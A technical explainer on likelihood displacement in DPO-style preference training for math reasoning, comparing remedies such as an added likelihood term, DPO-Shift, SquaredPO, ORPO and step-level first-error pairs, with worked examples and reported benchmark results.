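| Squared length of $g_w$ | Squared length of $g_l$ | Inner product | Chosen changes by | Rejected changes by |
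|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2C | −7C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1C | −4C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +1C |

The first row shows the intended effect of DPO, and the second shows displacement. In the third, training makes both solutions more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the gradient for the rejected solution was larger than the gradient for the chosen one, which favors displacement.

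Text that the two solutions share makes the inner product larger. Suppose two attempts at the bakery problem both write "30 − 5 =", diverge to "25" and "15", and then both continue with "rolls are left". In a toy model analyzed by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, the push up and the push down cancel before the split because the contexts are identical. At the split, the probability of "25" rises relative to that of "15".

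After the split, both solutions continue with the same words in almost the same context, and the push on a word is stronger when its probability is lower. Suppose "rolls" has a probability of 0.95 after "25", the correct number, and 0.90 after "15", the incorrect one. The upward push in the correct solution is proportional to 0.05, and the downward push in the incorrect solution is proportional to 0.10. The downward push is larger, so "rolls" becomes less likely in the correct solution too. This calculation assumes that the shared words are at least as probable after the correct number as after the incorrect one, and that pushes in one context carry over fully to the other. Each further shared word lowers the correct solution's probability further.

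Their experiment with GPT-2 small followed this pattern. The chosen response became more likely only when it was a single word. Its probability fell when both responses added "sentiment" after that word, and fell more when they added "sentiment based on my judgement".

Interference also occurs between pairs. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to updates for one response also changing the probabilities of others with related meanings.

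### Why two solutions to one problem are so similar

Pairs of sampled solutions are especially susceptible to these effects because the same model wrote both solutions, in the same style and answer format and about the same quantities. The two often share their first steps, and an incorrect solution may contain only one wrong number. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair about the meat needed for 24 hamburgers. The chosen and rejected solutions both divide 3 pounds by 8 to get 0.375, then multiply by 24 to get 9.

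The problem appears even in general chat data, where different models often wrote the two responses. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) computed the inner product for pairs from UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated chat responses, and found it was positive in 71.4% of them. In one example, the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." The paper also found that chosen responses lost probability on average on test prompts, so the effect isn't limited to the training examples.

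Counting shared words is nevertheless a poor way to find the troublesome pairs. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by several measures of similarity and trained separately on groups of 512. Edit distance didn't predict which groups would suffer displacement. A score based on the model's internal vectors ranked them perfectly. This score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), is

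$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{w}, \; \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{w} \Big\|^2$$

where $h_k^{w}$ and $h_{k'}^{l}$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is large when the two responses produce similar vectors. Choosing the pair with the greatest edit distance, as in *Self-Explore*, is therefore no guarantee against displacement.

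Razin and colleagues also noticed that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Almost all the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

### When displacement harms accuracy

A model's chance of solving a problem is the total probability of all its correct solutions:

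$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, r(x, y) = 1} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Any one solution contributes almost nothing to this sum. The chosen solution in the worked example had a log-probability of −40, which is a probability of about 4 in a billion billion, so the model would practically never have written it again word for word. If it becomes 55 times less likely and the freed probability goes to other correct solutions, accuracy doesn't fall.

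The effect also depends on where in the solution the drop in log-probability falls. If a drop of 4 is spread evenly over a 200-token solution, each token becomes only about 2% less likely. If it all falls on one token that had a probability of 0.99, that token's probability drops to about 0.02, and the model will almost always write something else there. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' analysis is somewhat reassuring, because it finds that the token where the solutions diverge gains probability and the shared text after it loses probability, although that text may include further calculations.

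The freed probability tends to go to outputs that were already likely, according to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025). *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarizes a related finding by Ren and Sutherland, the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected responses concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position. If the model usually solves a problem, the most likely continuation is probably correct, so displacement may be harmless or even helpful. On a hard problem, the most likely continuation may be a common mistake that is not in the pair.

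*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that displacement is especially harmful there because only a few responses are correct. This explanation seems too strong for word problems, which have one correct answer but many correct solutions. It is more convincing for problems that the model rarely solves.

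The clearest example of harm comes from outside mathematics. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and probability moved to compliant answers. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower CHES scores. Mathematical pairs resemble these mixed pairs because pairs chosen with an answer key never contain two correct solutions, but their wording may be more like that of two refusals.

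When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat with plain DPO on GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable, but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. When they started from a model already fine-tuned on the chosen solutions, the chosen log-probability dropped more sharply and accuracy fell from 65.2% to 60.3%. Displacement can therefore accompany a gain in accuracy, but it is a warning sign when the model already gives the chosen solutions high probability.

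### Long reasoning chains

Recent reasoning models write far longer solutions, which leave more room for interference. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a relative change of 20 in log-probability. Over 5,000 tokens, that averages 0.004 per token, so DPO can separate two long solutions through tiny changes in the probability of text unrelated to the error.

Pan and colleagues measured how often DPO fails to make the chosen solution more likely and the rejected one less likely. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 9,967 MATH problems from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are small models trained to imitate the larger model's long reasoning chains. They then followed 1,000 preference pairs through training. Under DPO, both solutions became less likely in 75.4% of the pairs, both became more likely in 21.2%, and only 3.4% changed as intended.

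SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each log-probability by the solution's length. Dividing by length stops a long solution from dominating the comparison merely because it has more tokens. In tests of SimPO, the two solutions still moved in the same direction in 85.6% of the pairs.

Accuracy also fell. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 54.8% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and at 92.4% on 500 MATH problems. DPO on one set of pairs reduced these scores to 51.3% and 90.4%, and SimPO on another set reduced them to 53.8% and 91.8%. The drops are small, and the AIME has only 30 problems, but Pan and colleagues averaged each score over 16 runs.

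Unlike the pairs described so far, these were meant to make solutions shorter. The chosen solution was short and correct, while the rejected one was longer and sometimes also correct. Training on such pairs lowers the probability of some correct solutions by design, and a longer rejected solution tends to raise the CHES score. The 3.4% figure may therefore be worse than random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions would give. But the preference for short solutions doesn't fully explain the lost accuracy. When Pan and colleagues added a likelihood term to DPO on the same pairs, the model's correct solutions became even shorter, but its accuracy rose above the starting level on both tests.

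## Adding a likelihood term to the loss

DPO controls only the gap between two solutions. To protect the chosen one, Pang and colleagues added a second loss that depends on it alone. They used the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the quantity that SFT minimizes, and named the whole procedure Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \, \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

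Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution, and α sets the weight of the likelihood term. At α = 0 the loss is plain DPO, and as α grows, training approaches SFT on the chosen solutions. The term adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$.

The term distinguishes the three outcomes in the earlier example, which all had a DPO loss of 0.127. Suppose α = 1 and the chosen solution has 100 tokens. Its log-probability starts at −40 and ends at −36, −40 or −44, so the term is 0.36, 0.40 or 0.44. The total loss is now lowest when the correct solution becomes more likely.

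Without the division by length, the term would raise the chosen solution's likelihood 20 times as strongly as DPO does at the start of training, and the rejected solution would have little effect. But dividing by length gives each token in a short solution more weight than each token in a long one. Lanchantin and colleagues observed that the term can therefore favor shorter solutions.

### How the two pulls compare

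Both parts of the loss push the chosen solution's log-probability up. DPO does so with strength $\beta(1 - \sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the margin, and the likelihood term with strength $\alpha/|y_w|$. With β = 0.1, α = 1 and 100 tokens, DPO starts at 0.05 and the term at 0.01. DPO's pull fades as the margin grows, while the term's strength stays the same. They are equal when

$$m = \log\left(\frac{\beta |y_w|}{\alpha} - 1\right)$$

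which is about 2.2 in this case. Beyond that margin, training on the pair increasingly resembles SFT. The crossover comes later for longer solutions:

| Tokens in the chosen solution | DPO's pull at the start | Likelihood term's pull | Margin at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 4.6 |
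| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 6.2 |

A value of α that suits 100-token solutions may therefore be too small for the long chains of recent reasoning models.

The term can stop displacement well before it becomes the stronger pull, because it only has to make up a shortfall. In the notation of the previous section, with $\eta$ as the step size, one small step changes the chosen log-probability by approximately

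$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta \left[\beta(1 - \sigma(m)) \left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right) + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \|g_w\|^2\right]$$

The pair that showed displacement in the previous section had squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. At the start, DPO contributes 0.05 × (4 − 5) = −0.05 and the likelihood term contributes 0.01 × 4 = +0.04, so the chosen solution still loses a little probability. When the margin reaches 0.4, DPO's weight has dropped to 0.04 and the two contributions cancel. After that, the chosen solution gains probability. Real gradients change during training, so these figures are only illustrative, but a fairly weak likelihood term can reverse displacement early.

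For the same pair, the likelihood term on its own would shrink the margin. Raising the chosen solution also raises the rejected one in proportion to their inner product, which is 5 here, while the chosen one rises in proportion to only 4. The likelihood term and DPO balance at a margin of about 3.4, so the margin stops growing there, whereas under plain DPO it would grow without end.

### Results with Llama 2

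Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and used only the training problems that come with each test. Besides the GSM8K pairs described earlier, they formed 15 pairs from 20 solutions for each MATH problem and 20 pairs from 30 solutions for each ARC-Challenge question. They tried four values of α and four of β and chose α = 1 and β = 0.1 for GSM8K. To decide when to stop training on GSM8K, they measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out training problems, then retrained for the same number of steps with those problems included.

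The table gives accuracy in percent, with greedy decoding unless it says otherwise.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO alone | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO alone | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
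| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |
| No training, majority vote over 32 samples | 70.7 | 18.8 | 82.9 |
| Last round, majority vote over 32 samples | 88.7 | 29.1 | 87.9 |

The first round and DPO alone used the same preference pairs, so comparing them best isolates the effect of the likelihood term. The term added 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH, where DPO alone did not improve accuracy, and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge.

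These gains follow a pattern that Pang and colleagues don't discuss. On each test, the gain from the combined loss is close to the sum of the gains from SFT and DPO alone. On GSM8K, SFT gained 9.6 points and DPO 6.2, for a sum of 15.8, while the combined loss gained 17.5. On MATH, the sum is 4.2 and the combined gain is 5.2. On ARC-Challenge, both are 7.0. Accuracy gains don't have to add up like this, and three tests on one model are few, but the pattern fits the explanation that the likelihood term helps because SFT helps. On MATH, SFT alone came within a point of the combined loss, so the incorrect solutions contributed little in that round.

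On GSM8K, the likelihood term has to be present during DPO, and running SFT beforehand does not replace it. In the controls, SFT followed by DPO did worse than SFT alone, while SFT followed by the combined loss scored 73.1%, the same as the combined loss without prior SFT.

Another control tested whether later rounds help only because they supply more pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round raised it to 78.0%. Doubling the SFT data raised SFT accuracy from 65.2% to 66.9%. More data from the same model therefore explains only part of the improvement between rounds.

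### Does the term work by preventing displacement?

Pang and colleagues suggest that adding a likelihood term to the DPO loss may improve accuracy. They argue that DPO alone makes the chosen solutions less likely, which hurts accuracy, and that the added term keeps their probability up.

The first step of this argument holds on GSM8K, as the previous section showed. It is weaker on MATH and ARC-Challenge, where the chosen log-probabilities barely rose under DPO alone but didn't fall. The likelihood term still added 5.3 points on MATH. The claim would hold more broadly under a looser definition. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* uses "lazy likelihood displacement" for any case in which a correct answer's probability falls or rises only marginally. By that definition, all three datasets showed displacement, including ARC-Challenge, where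 DPO alone still gained five points.

The likelihood term almost certainly raises the probability of the chosen solutions. The loss rewards this directly, and the log-probability curves show it on all three datasets.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that accuracy falls because the chosen solutions lose probability. The curves show only that accuracy and probability moved together on GSM8K. The likelihood term changes everything that SFT changes, so comparing training with and without it can't isolate the effect of displacement. High probability for the chosen solutions is not enough for high accuracy, because SFT also raised it and reached only 65.2%. SFT made the rejected solutions more likely too, until they were almost as likely as the chosen ones. Similarly, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) found in *ORPO* that fine-tuning a small model, OPT-350M, on the preferred replies from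 a chat dataset also raised the probability of the dispreferred replies, which sometimes ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), adding the likelihood term reduced displacement but lowered accuracy. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and solved math problems by writing Python code and reading its output. They were trained with SFT on 510,000 solutions, then with three rounds of a DPO variant. The average log-probability of the chosen solutions was −126 with the likelihood term and −166 without it.

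The term did help in the same study when the starting model had underfitted its SFT data, which suggests that it supplies SFT the model still needs. Llama-2-70B-Chat was a general chat model, and Pang and colleagues gave it no mathematical fine-tuning before most of their runs, so it may still have had much to learn from correct solutions.

Their SFT control complicates this explanation, because the term added 12.8 points even after SFT on the chosen solutions. The two findings are compatible if that SFT was too light for the model to learn all it could from the solutions, which is plausible because it used one round of pairs from 7,500 problems. The term may also keep DPO from undoing what the model learned in SFT, an effect that would matter only when DPO is doing damage.

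A better test of the displacement explanation would use a penalty that acts only when a correct solution loses probability, since such a penalty doesn't also act as SFT. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, ran a similar test with GRPO on models that answer factual questions using a search engine. Their penalty applies only when the overall probability of something the model wrote, such as a search query, has fallen, and only to the tokens responsible for the drop.

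Without the penalty, the probability of correct responses stayed flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 while the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. Deng and colleagues also took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at different points in training, applied one GRPO update per question and measured the probability of correct responses again. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions. With the penalty, training remained stable. Scores across seven question-answering tests were 45.2% higher in relative terms than with plain GRPO for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 37.1% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model.

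This is the best evidence that displacement can itself do harm, and even ruin a run when it is severe. However, the comparison is with runs that collapsed, and searching puts outside text into the model's context, which ordinary math solutions don't do. Mild displacement seems tolerable, since correct responses lost probability for about 60 steps in the middle phase while the reward improved, much as accuracy on GSM8K rose under DPO alone.

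Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the likelihood term is necessary when the training solutions come from elsewhere, such as another model. In their experiments, the model wrote nearly all of its own training solutions, so both members of a pair started with reasonably high probability. Unfamiliar solutions start with low probability, so the model could learn more from the likelihood term, but the term would also pull it toward another writer's style.

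### Other ways to protect the chosen solution

Several other losses target displacement without adding a full SFT objective. Let $a$ be the change in the chosen solution's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $b$ the corresponding change for the rejected solution. The DPO margin is then $\beta(a - b)$, and each of the next three methods replaces this margin with a different quantity.

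DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses

$$\beta\big(a - b - \lambda \max(0, -a)\big)$$

DPO-Positive's extra penalty is zero as long as the chosen solution is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Below that level, every further drop counts $1 + \lambda$ times. Unlike the likelihood term, DPO-Positive gives no extra reward for raising the chosen solution's likelihood above that level. Pipano and colleagues describe such penalties as ad hoc and point out that they add a setting to tune, λ.

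DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, weakens the push on the rejected solution instead:

$$\beta(a - f b), \quad 0 < f < 1$$

In the displacement example above, with f = 0.75, the first step changes the chosen solution's log-probability in proportion to 4 − 0.75 × 5 = +0.25, compared with −1 under DPO. The rejected solution's log-probability also falls less, in proportion to −1.75 compared with −4 under DPO, so the margin grows more slowly. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general when the two gradients overlap in the usual way.

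Once a pair's chosen solution has lost probability, DPO-Positive's formula becomes $\beta((1+\lambda)a - b)$, which is DPO-Shift with $f = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and a larger β. DPO-Positive applies this correction only to such pairs, while DPO-Shift applies it to every pair throughout training.

The table shows these losses for the three outcomes from the earlier example, with β = 0.1. Training favors outcomes with lower loss.

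| Loss | Chosen rises by 4, rejected falls by 16 | Chosen unchanged, rejected falls by 20 | Chosen falls by 4, rejected falls by 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1, 100 tokens | 0.487 | 0.527 | 0.567 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 0.184 | 0.201 | 0.220 |

With λ = 5, the DPO-Positive loss is 0.693 for both the third outcome and the untrained model. The DPO-Shift loss differs only slightly between the outcomes.

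Yang and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench, a chat test graded from 1 to 10 by another model. Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with DPO, and no fixed value of f did better, but it reached 7.04 when f rose from 0.95 to 1 during training. A small correction can therefore help, but a large one removes too much of what the model learns from rejected responses. Correcting in the opposite direction is worse, and with f = 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

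Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty from which DPO derives. They consider a family of penalties, called f-divergences, in which each response contributes according to some function $f(t)$ of the ratio $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (unrelated to the f in DPO-Shift). For ordinary DPO this function is $t \log t$, whose lowest point at $t = 1/e$ is the source of the 37% ceiling described in the previous section. They call a function displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at $t = 1$ or higher. One such function is $(\log t)^2/2$, which leads to a loss named SquaredPO. In place of the margin it has

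$$\beta\left(a e^{-a} - b e^{-b}\right)$$

The exponentials make this loss behave very differently from DPO. If the chosen solution's log-probability falls by 4, its contribution is −4β under DPO and about −218β under SquaredPO. If it rises, its contribution peaks at $a = 1$, when the solution is about 2.7 times as likely as before, and then shrinks. The loss thus discourages large changes in either direction, whereas the likelihood term keeps pushing the chosen solution's log-probability up. For the rejected solution, at β = 0.1, a fall of 2.2 in log-probability contributes as much as a fall of 20 does under DPO, so small changes are enough to remove most of the loss.

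Pipano and colleagues compared DPO with SquaredPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the summaries against the original model's. After one pass over the data, DPO won 51.8% of the comparisons and SquaredPO 50.8%, which is no real difference. After four passes, DPO had dropped to 34.7%, while SquaredPO was at 51.0%. Chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO mainly protects against training for too long, and stopping DPO after one pass would have done about as well here. Pipano and colleagues also prove that displacement resistance is necessary to rule out displacement, but they don't prove that it is sufficient.

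ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues introduced, reverses the priorities. SFT is the main loss, and the preference signal is a small addition to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P_w/(1 - P_w)}{P_l/(1 - P_l)}\right)$$

In ORPO's loss, $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the average probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected solutions (geometric means). Dividing $P$ by $1 - P$ turns a probability into odds, so the preference loss compares the odds of the two solutions. If $P_w = 0.8$ and $P_l = 0.7$, the odds are 4 and 2.33, their ratio is 1.71 and the preference loss is 0.46. Raising $P_w$ to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.23. ORPO needs no separate SFT stage and no reference model, which saves memory and computation. Without a reference model, it compares the current probabilities of the two solutions, while DPO compares how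 far each has moved from its probability under the reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the SFT part of the loss as regularization that DPO lacks.

Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's chat replies with those of an older model. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 71.8% of these comparisons after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. Yang, Ma and Liu later used ORPO in weak-to-strong training.

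All these comparisons used chat or summary data, where the preference between responses is a matter of taste and the two are often similar. For mathematical reasoning, the likelihood term has far more direct evidence behind it than DPO-Shift or SquaredPO. However, it indiscriminately raises the probability of every token in the chosen solution. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that much of the displacement comes from a few outlier tokens whose probability drops steeply. A regularizer aimed at those tokens kept the probability of chosen responses roughly level during DPO. If the same holds for long solutions, a targeted penalty could prevent displacement while affecting the rest of the text less.

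### When the model resamples its solutions often

Pang and colleagues' model trained for thousands of steps on each set of pairs, which gave displacement time to build up. The term appears to matter less when training uses fresher solutions. Lanchantin and colleagues added it at full strength (α = 1) to DPO on math problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sampling new solutions at every step or at intervals. It improved neither accuracy on the validation problems nor the variety of the model's output. They explain that the term had little to correct because the chosen solutions' probability didn't fall much in these runs even without it.

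That explanation makes sense. A solution the current model has just written usually has a fairly high probability, and the model moves on to new pairs before DPO can drive the probabilities within the old pairs far apart. Most of these runs also updated the reference model along with the one that generated solutions, which resets the margins. But the offline runs didn't include the term, so the experiment can't show that resampling made it redundant. Llama 3.1 was also much better at math than Llama 2 to begin with, and may have had less to gain from extra SFT.

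Displacement can occur even with fresh samples. GRPO samples new responses at every step, and Deng and colleagues still saw runs collapse. The likelihood term can also be useful for reasons other than preventing displacement. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with a version of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, and added an NLL loss on the correct solutions with a weight of 0.1. Most samples on hard problems are wrong, and they wanted the model to learn as much as possible from the few correct ones. The model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME with the extra loss and 54% without it. Each score averages 32 attempts at every problem, and three repeats of the full method all peaked at 60% or 61%, so the difference is probably real.

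The added loss may make the model settle too soon on the solutions it already finds. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reimplemented this method, including the extra loss, on the Qwen3-4B model. Accuracy rose quickly, then leveled off after about 200 steps as the model's outputs lost variety too fast. The reimplementation combined several techniques, so the NLL loss may not be the cause, but rewarding a model for repeating its own correct solutions would likely reduce variety.

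## What a model learns from the difference between two solutions

The usual explanation for why preference pairs improve reasoning is that the loss raises the probability of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one. On this account, the model learns the difference in correctness between the two and therefore makes fewer errors of the kind found in the rejected solution.

A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem also differ in wording, length and order of steps, and the DPO loss acts on all of these differences at once. A higher score after training shows that something in the pairs helped, but not that the correctness of the chosen solution caused the improvement.

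Training can also reduce the share of its own errors that a model catches. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs of solutions raised a model's GSM8K accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%, but when the model checked its own answers, it flagged only 44.7% of its errors, compared with 67.8% before training. Part of this drop may have occurred because training removed mostly the errors that were easy to spot. This can't explain all of it, because unflagged wrong answers rose from about 5.4% of all problems to 7.4%.

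### Credit assignment

A label on a whole solution doesn't show which step went wrong. Credit assignment is the task of working that out. The usual tool is the value of a prefix, which is the chance that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from the first $i$ steps, $s_{1:i}$:

$$V(s_{1:i}) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid x, s_{1:i})$$

Researchers estimate the value of a partial solution by sampling several continuations from it and taking the fraction that end correctly. Before the first step, the value is the solve rate, $p$. A step's advantage is how much it changes the value.

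Suppose the model has a solve rate of 0.60 on the bakery problem (three trays of ten rolls, five rolls sold) and writes this incorrect solution:

| Step | Text | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are three trays of ten rolls. | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 × 10 = 30 rolls. | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Five sold from each tray makes 3 × 5 = 15. | 0.10 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 30 − 15 = 15 rolls are left. | 0 | −0.10 |

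Step three is the critical error. The value drops there, but not to zero, because the model occasionally rereads the question and corrects itself. The arithmetic in step four is correct but uses a wrong number.

DPO lowers the probability of all four steps in the rejected solution with the same weight. If the chosen solution opens with the same words, the increase and decrease in probability for steps one and two cancel out. If the wording differs, training makes these two good steps less likely. Training also makes bad steps in the chosen solution more likely. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a model solving a problem about a girl saving for a $100 wallet doubled 100 to get 200 for no reason, then ignored the result and reached the correct answer.

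These misplaced pushes partly average out when the model itself wrote both solutions. Averaged over random correct solutions, the gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla p / p$, where $\nabla p$ is the direction that raises the solve rate fastest. Averaged over random incorrect ones, it is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Subtracting gives the average direction of the first DPO update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

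The first update raises the solve rate on average, even though nobody has marked the individual steps. Good steps appear in rejected solutions too, but they are more common in chosen ones, so the whole-solution label is noisy but not systematically wrong. This result holds only at the start of training, and it fails if a different model wrote the chosen solutions. With only a few pairs per problem, the update may also be very noisy.

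Another way to reduce the noise is to give both solutions the same opening steps, so that they differ only in what comes next. Setlur and colleagues prove that if the chosen next step is sampled according to its advantage over the rejected one, the best model under DPO satisfies

$$\pi(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1}) \, e^{A_i/\beta}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of step $i$. With β = 0.1, the four bakery steps have their probabilities multiplied by 1, 1.6, 0.004 and 0.37 before rescaling. Nearly all of the penalty falls on step three.

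### Pairs built around the first critical error

Setlur and colleagues tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH. With SFT on $D$ of these problems, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Doubling the data therefore removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

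Adding the model's own correct solutions helped about as much as doubling the data, partly because they are easier to learn. The original model assigned them higher probability than the solutions from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini. Even with only one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions gave accuracy more than a point higher than training on those from the larger models.

Standard DPO on whole solutions did not improve on SFT. Its performance stayed flat as the number of problems grew, and adjusting β didn't fully prevent accuracy from falling. Pairing solutions with the greatest edit distance between them helped somewhat.

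In the version that worked, Setlur and colleagues took eight incorrect solutions to each problem and estimated the value after every step. They cut each solution off at the first step with the lowest value and used the shortened text as the rejected member of the pair. With these pairs, errors kept falling as the data grew, and the models did as well as SFT would with about eight times as many problems. SFT improves slowly with more data, so at the rates above, eight times the data means only about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH.

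Standard DPO raised the measured value of only the irrelevant steps, while training on the first-error pairs raised the value of every step. This is fairly direct evidence that the model was not learning to avoid critical errors from the standard pairs.

In the standard pairs, however, only the rejected solutions came from the model being trained. The chosen ones came from the original synthetic data, written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini. DPO could therefore widen the margin by favoring the larger models' style, and the averaging argument above doesn't apply. The algorithm for first-error pairs draws chosen solutions from both the synthetic data and the model's own correct ones, so authorship may account for some of the difference. The flat curve is good evidence against standard pairs with mixed authorship, but weak evidence against pairs in which one model wrote both solutions.

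Two further experiments support the view that individual steps matter. In one, Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into correct solutions, and SFT on these solutions made the model worse. Training on first-error pairs then raised its accuracy by more than 6 points. In the other, they added pairs in which the rejected step was a weak step from a correct solution. This further lowered the error rate on MATH at every data size.

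First-error pairs depend on reliable value estimates. In the bakery example, five continuations from step three all fail 59% of the time, and the method then correctly treats the step as an error. If at least one succeeds, the step looks recoverable, and the method may place the error one step too late. The estimates can also be misleading when a model has memorized its training data. In a toy graph path-finding task, first-error pairs sharply reduced test errors for a lightly trained model but not for an overtrained one, whose memorized steps already had high values.

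Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, and a written critique may locate errors with less. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) tests a method in which a model rescores a solution after receiving extra information. With a critique, the training signal rose only at the sentences containing errors. With a reference solution, the signal at those sentences moved together with the signal at ordinary ones.

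### Whole solutions from one model

Hwang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because the model wrote both solutions in each of their whole-solution pairs. They defined the first error as the first step from which all four sampled continuations failed. For the step-level pairs, they moved the steps before the error into the prompt. The chosen text was a correct continuation from that point. The table gives accuracy in percent for DeepSeek-Math-7B after DPO.

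| Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole incorrect solution | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| First error and everything after it | 75.9 | 36.8 |
| First error only | 78.5 | 37.7 |

This model scored 34.8% on MATH before DPO, and training on whole-solution pairs raised its score by only 0.1 points. This small gain makes it less likely that the mixture of authors fully explains Setlur and colleagues' flat curve. Exempting the steps before the error from the penalty helped more on MATH, while exempting the steps after it helped more on GSM8K. The step-level pairs also required extra sampling and supplied new correct continuations, so the placement of the penalty doesn't explain all of their advantage.

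Training on pairs of whole solutions can improve accuracy. With about 5,800 pairs, Hwang and colleagues raised Mistral-7B from 63.7% to 66.6% on GSM8K. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (Jiao, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports larger gains from training on multiple-choice logic questions. DPO on correct and incorrect solutions raised Llama 2 7B from 45.5% to 53.1% on LogiQA-v2, the dataset used for training, and from 53.4% to 60.4% on ReClor, a different dataset.

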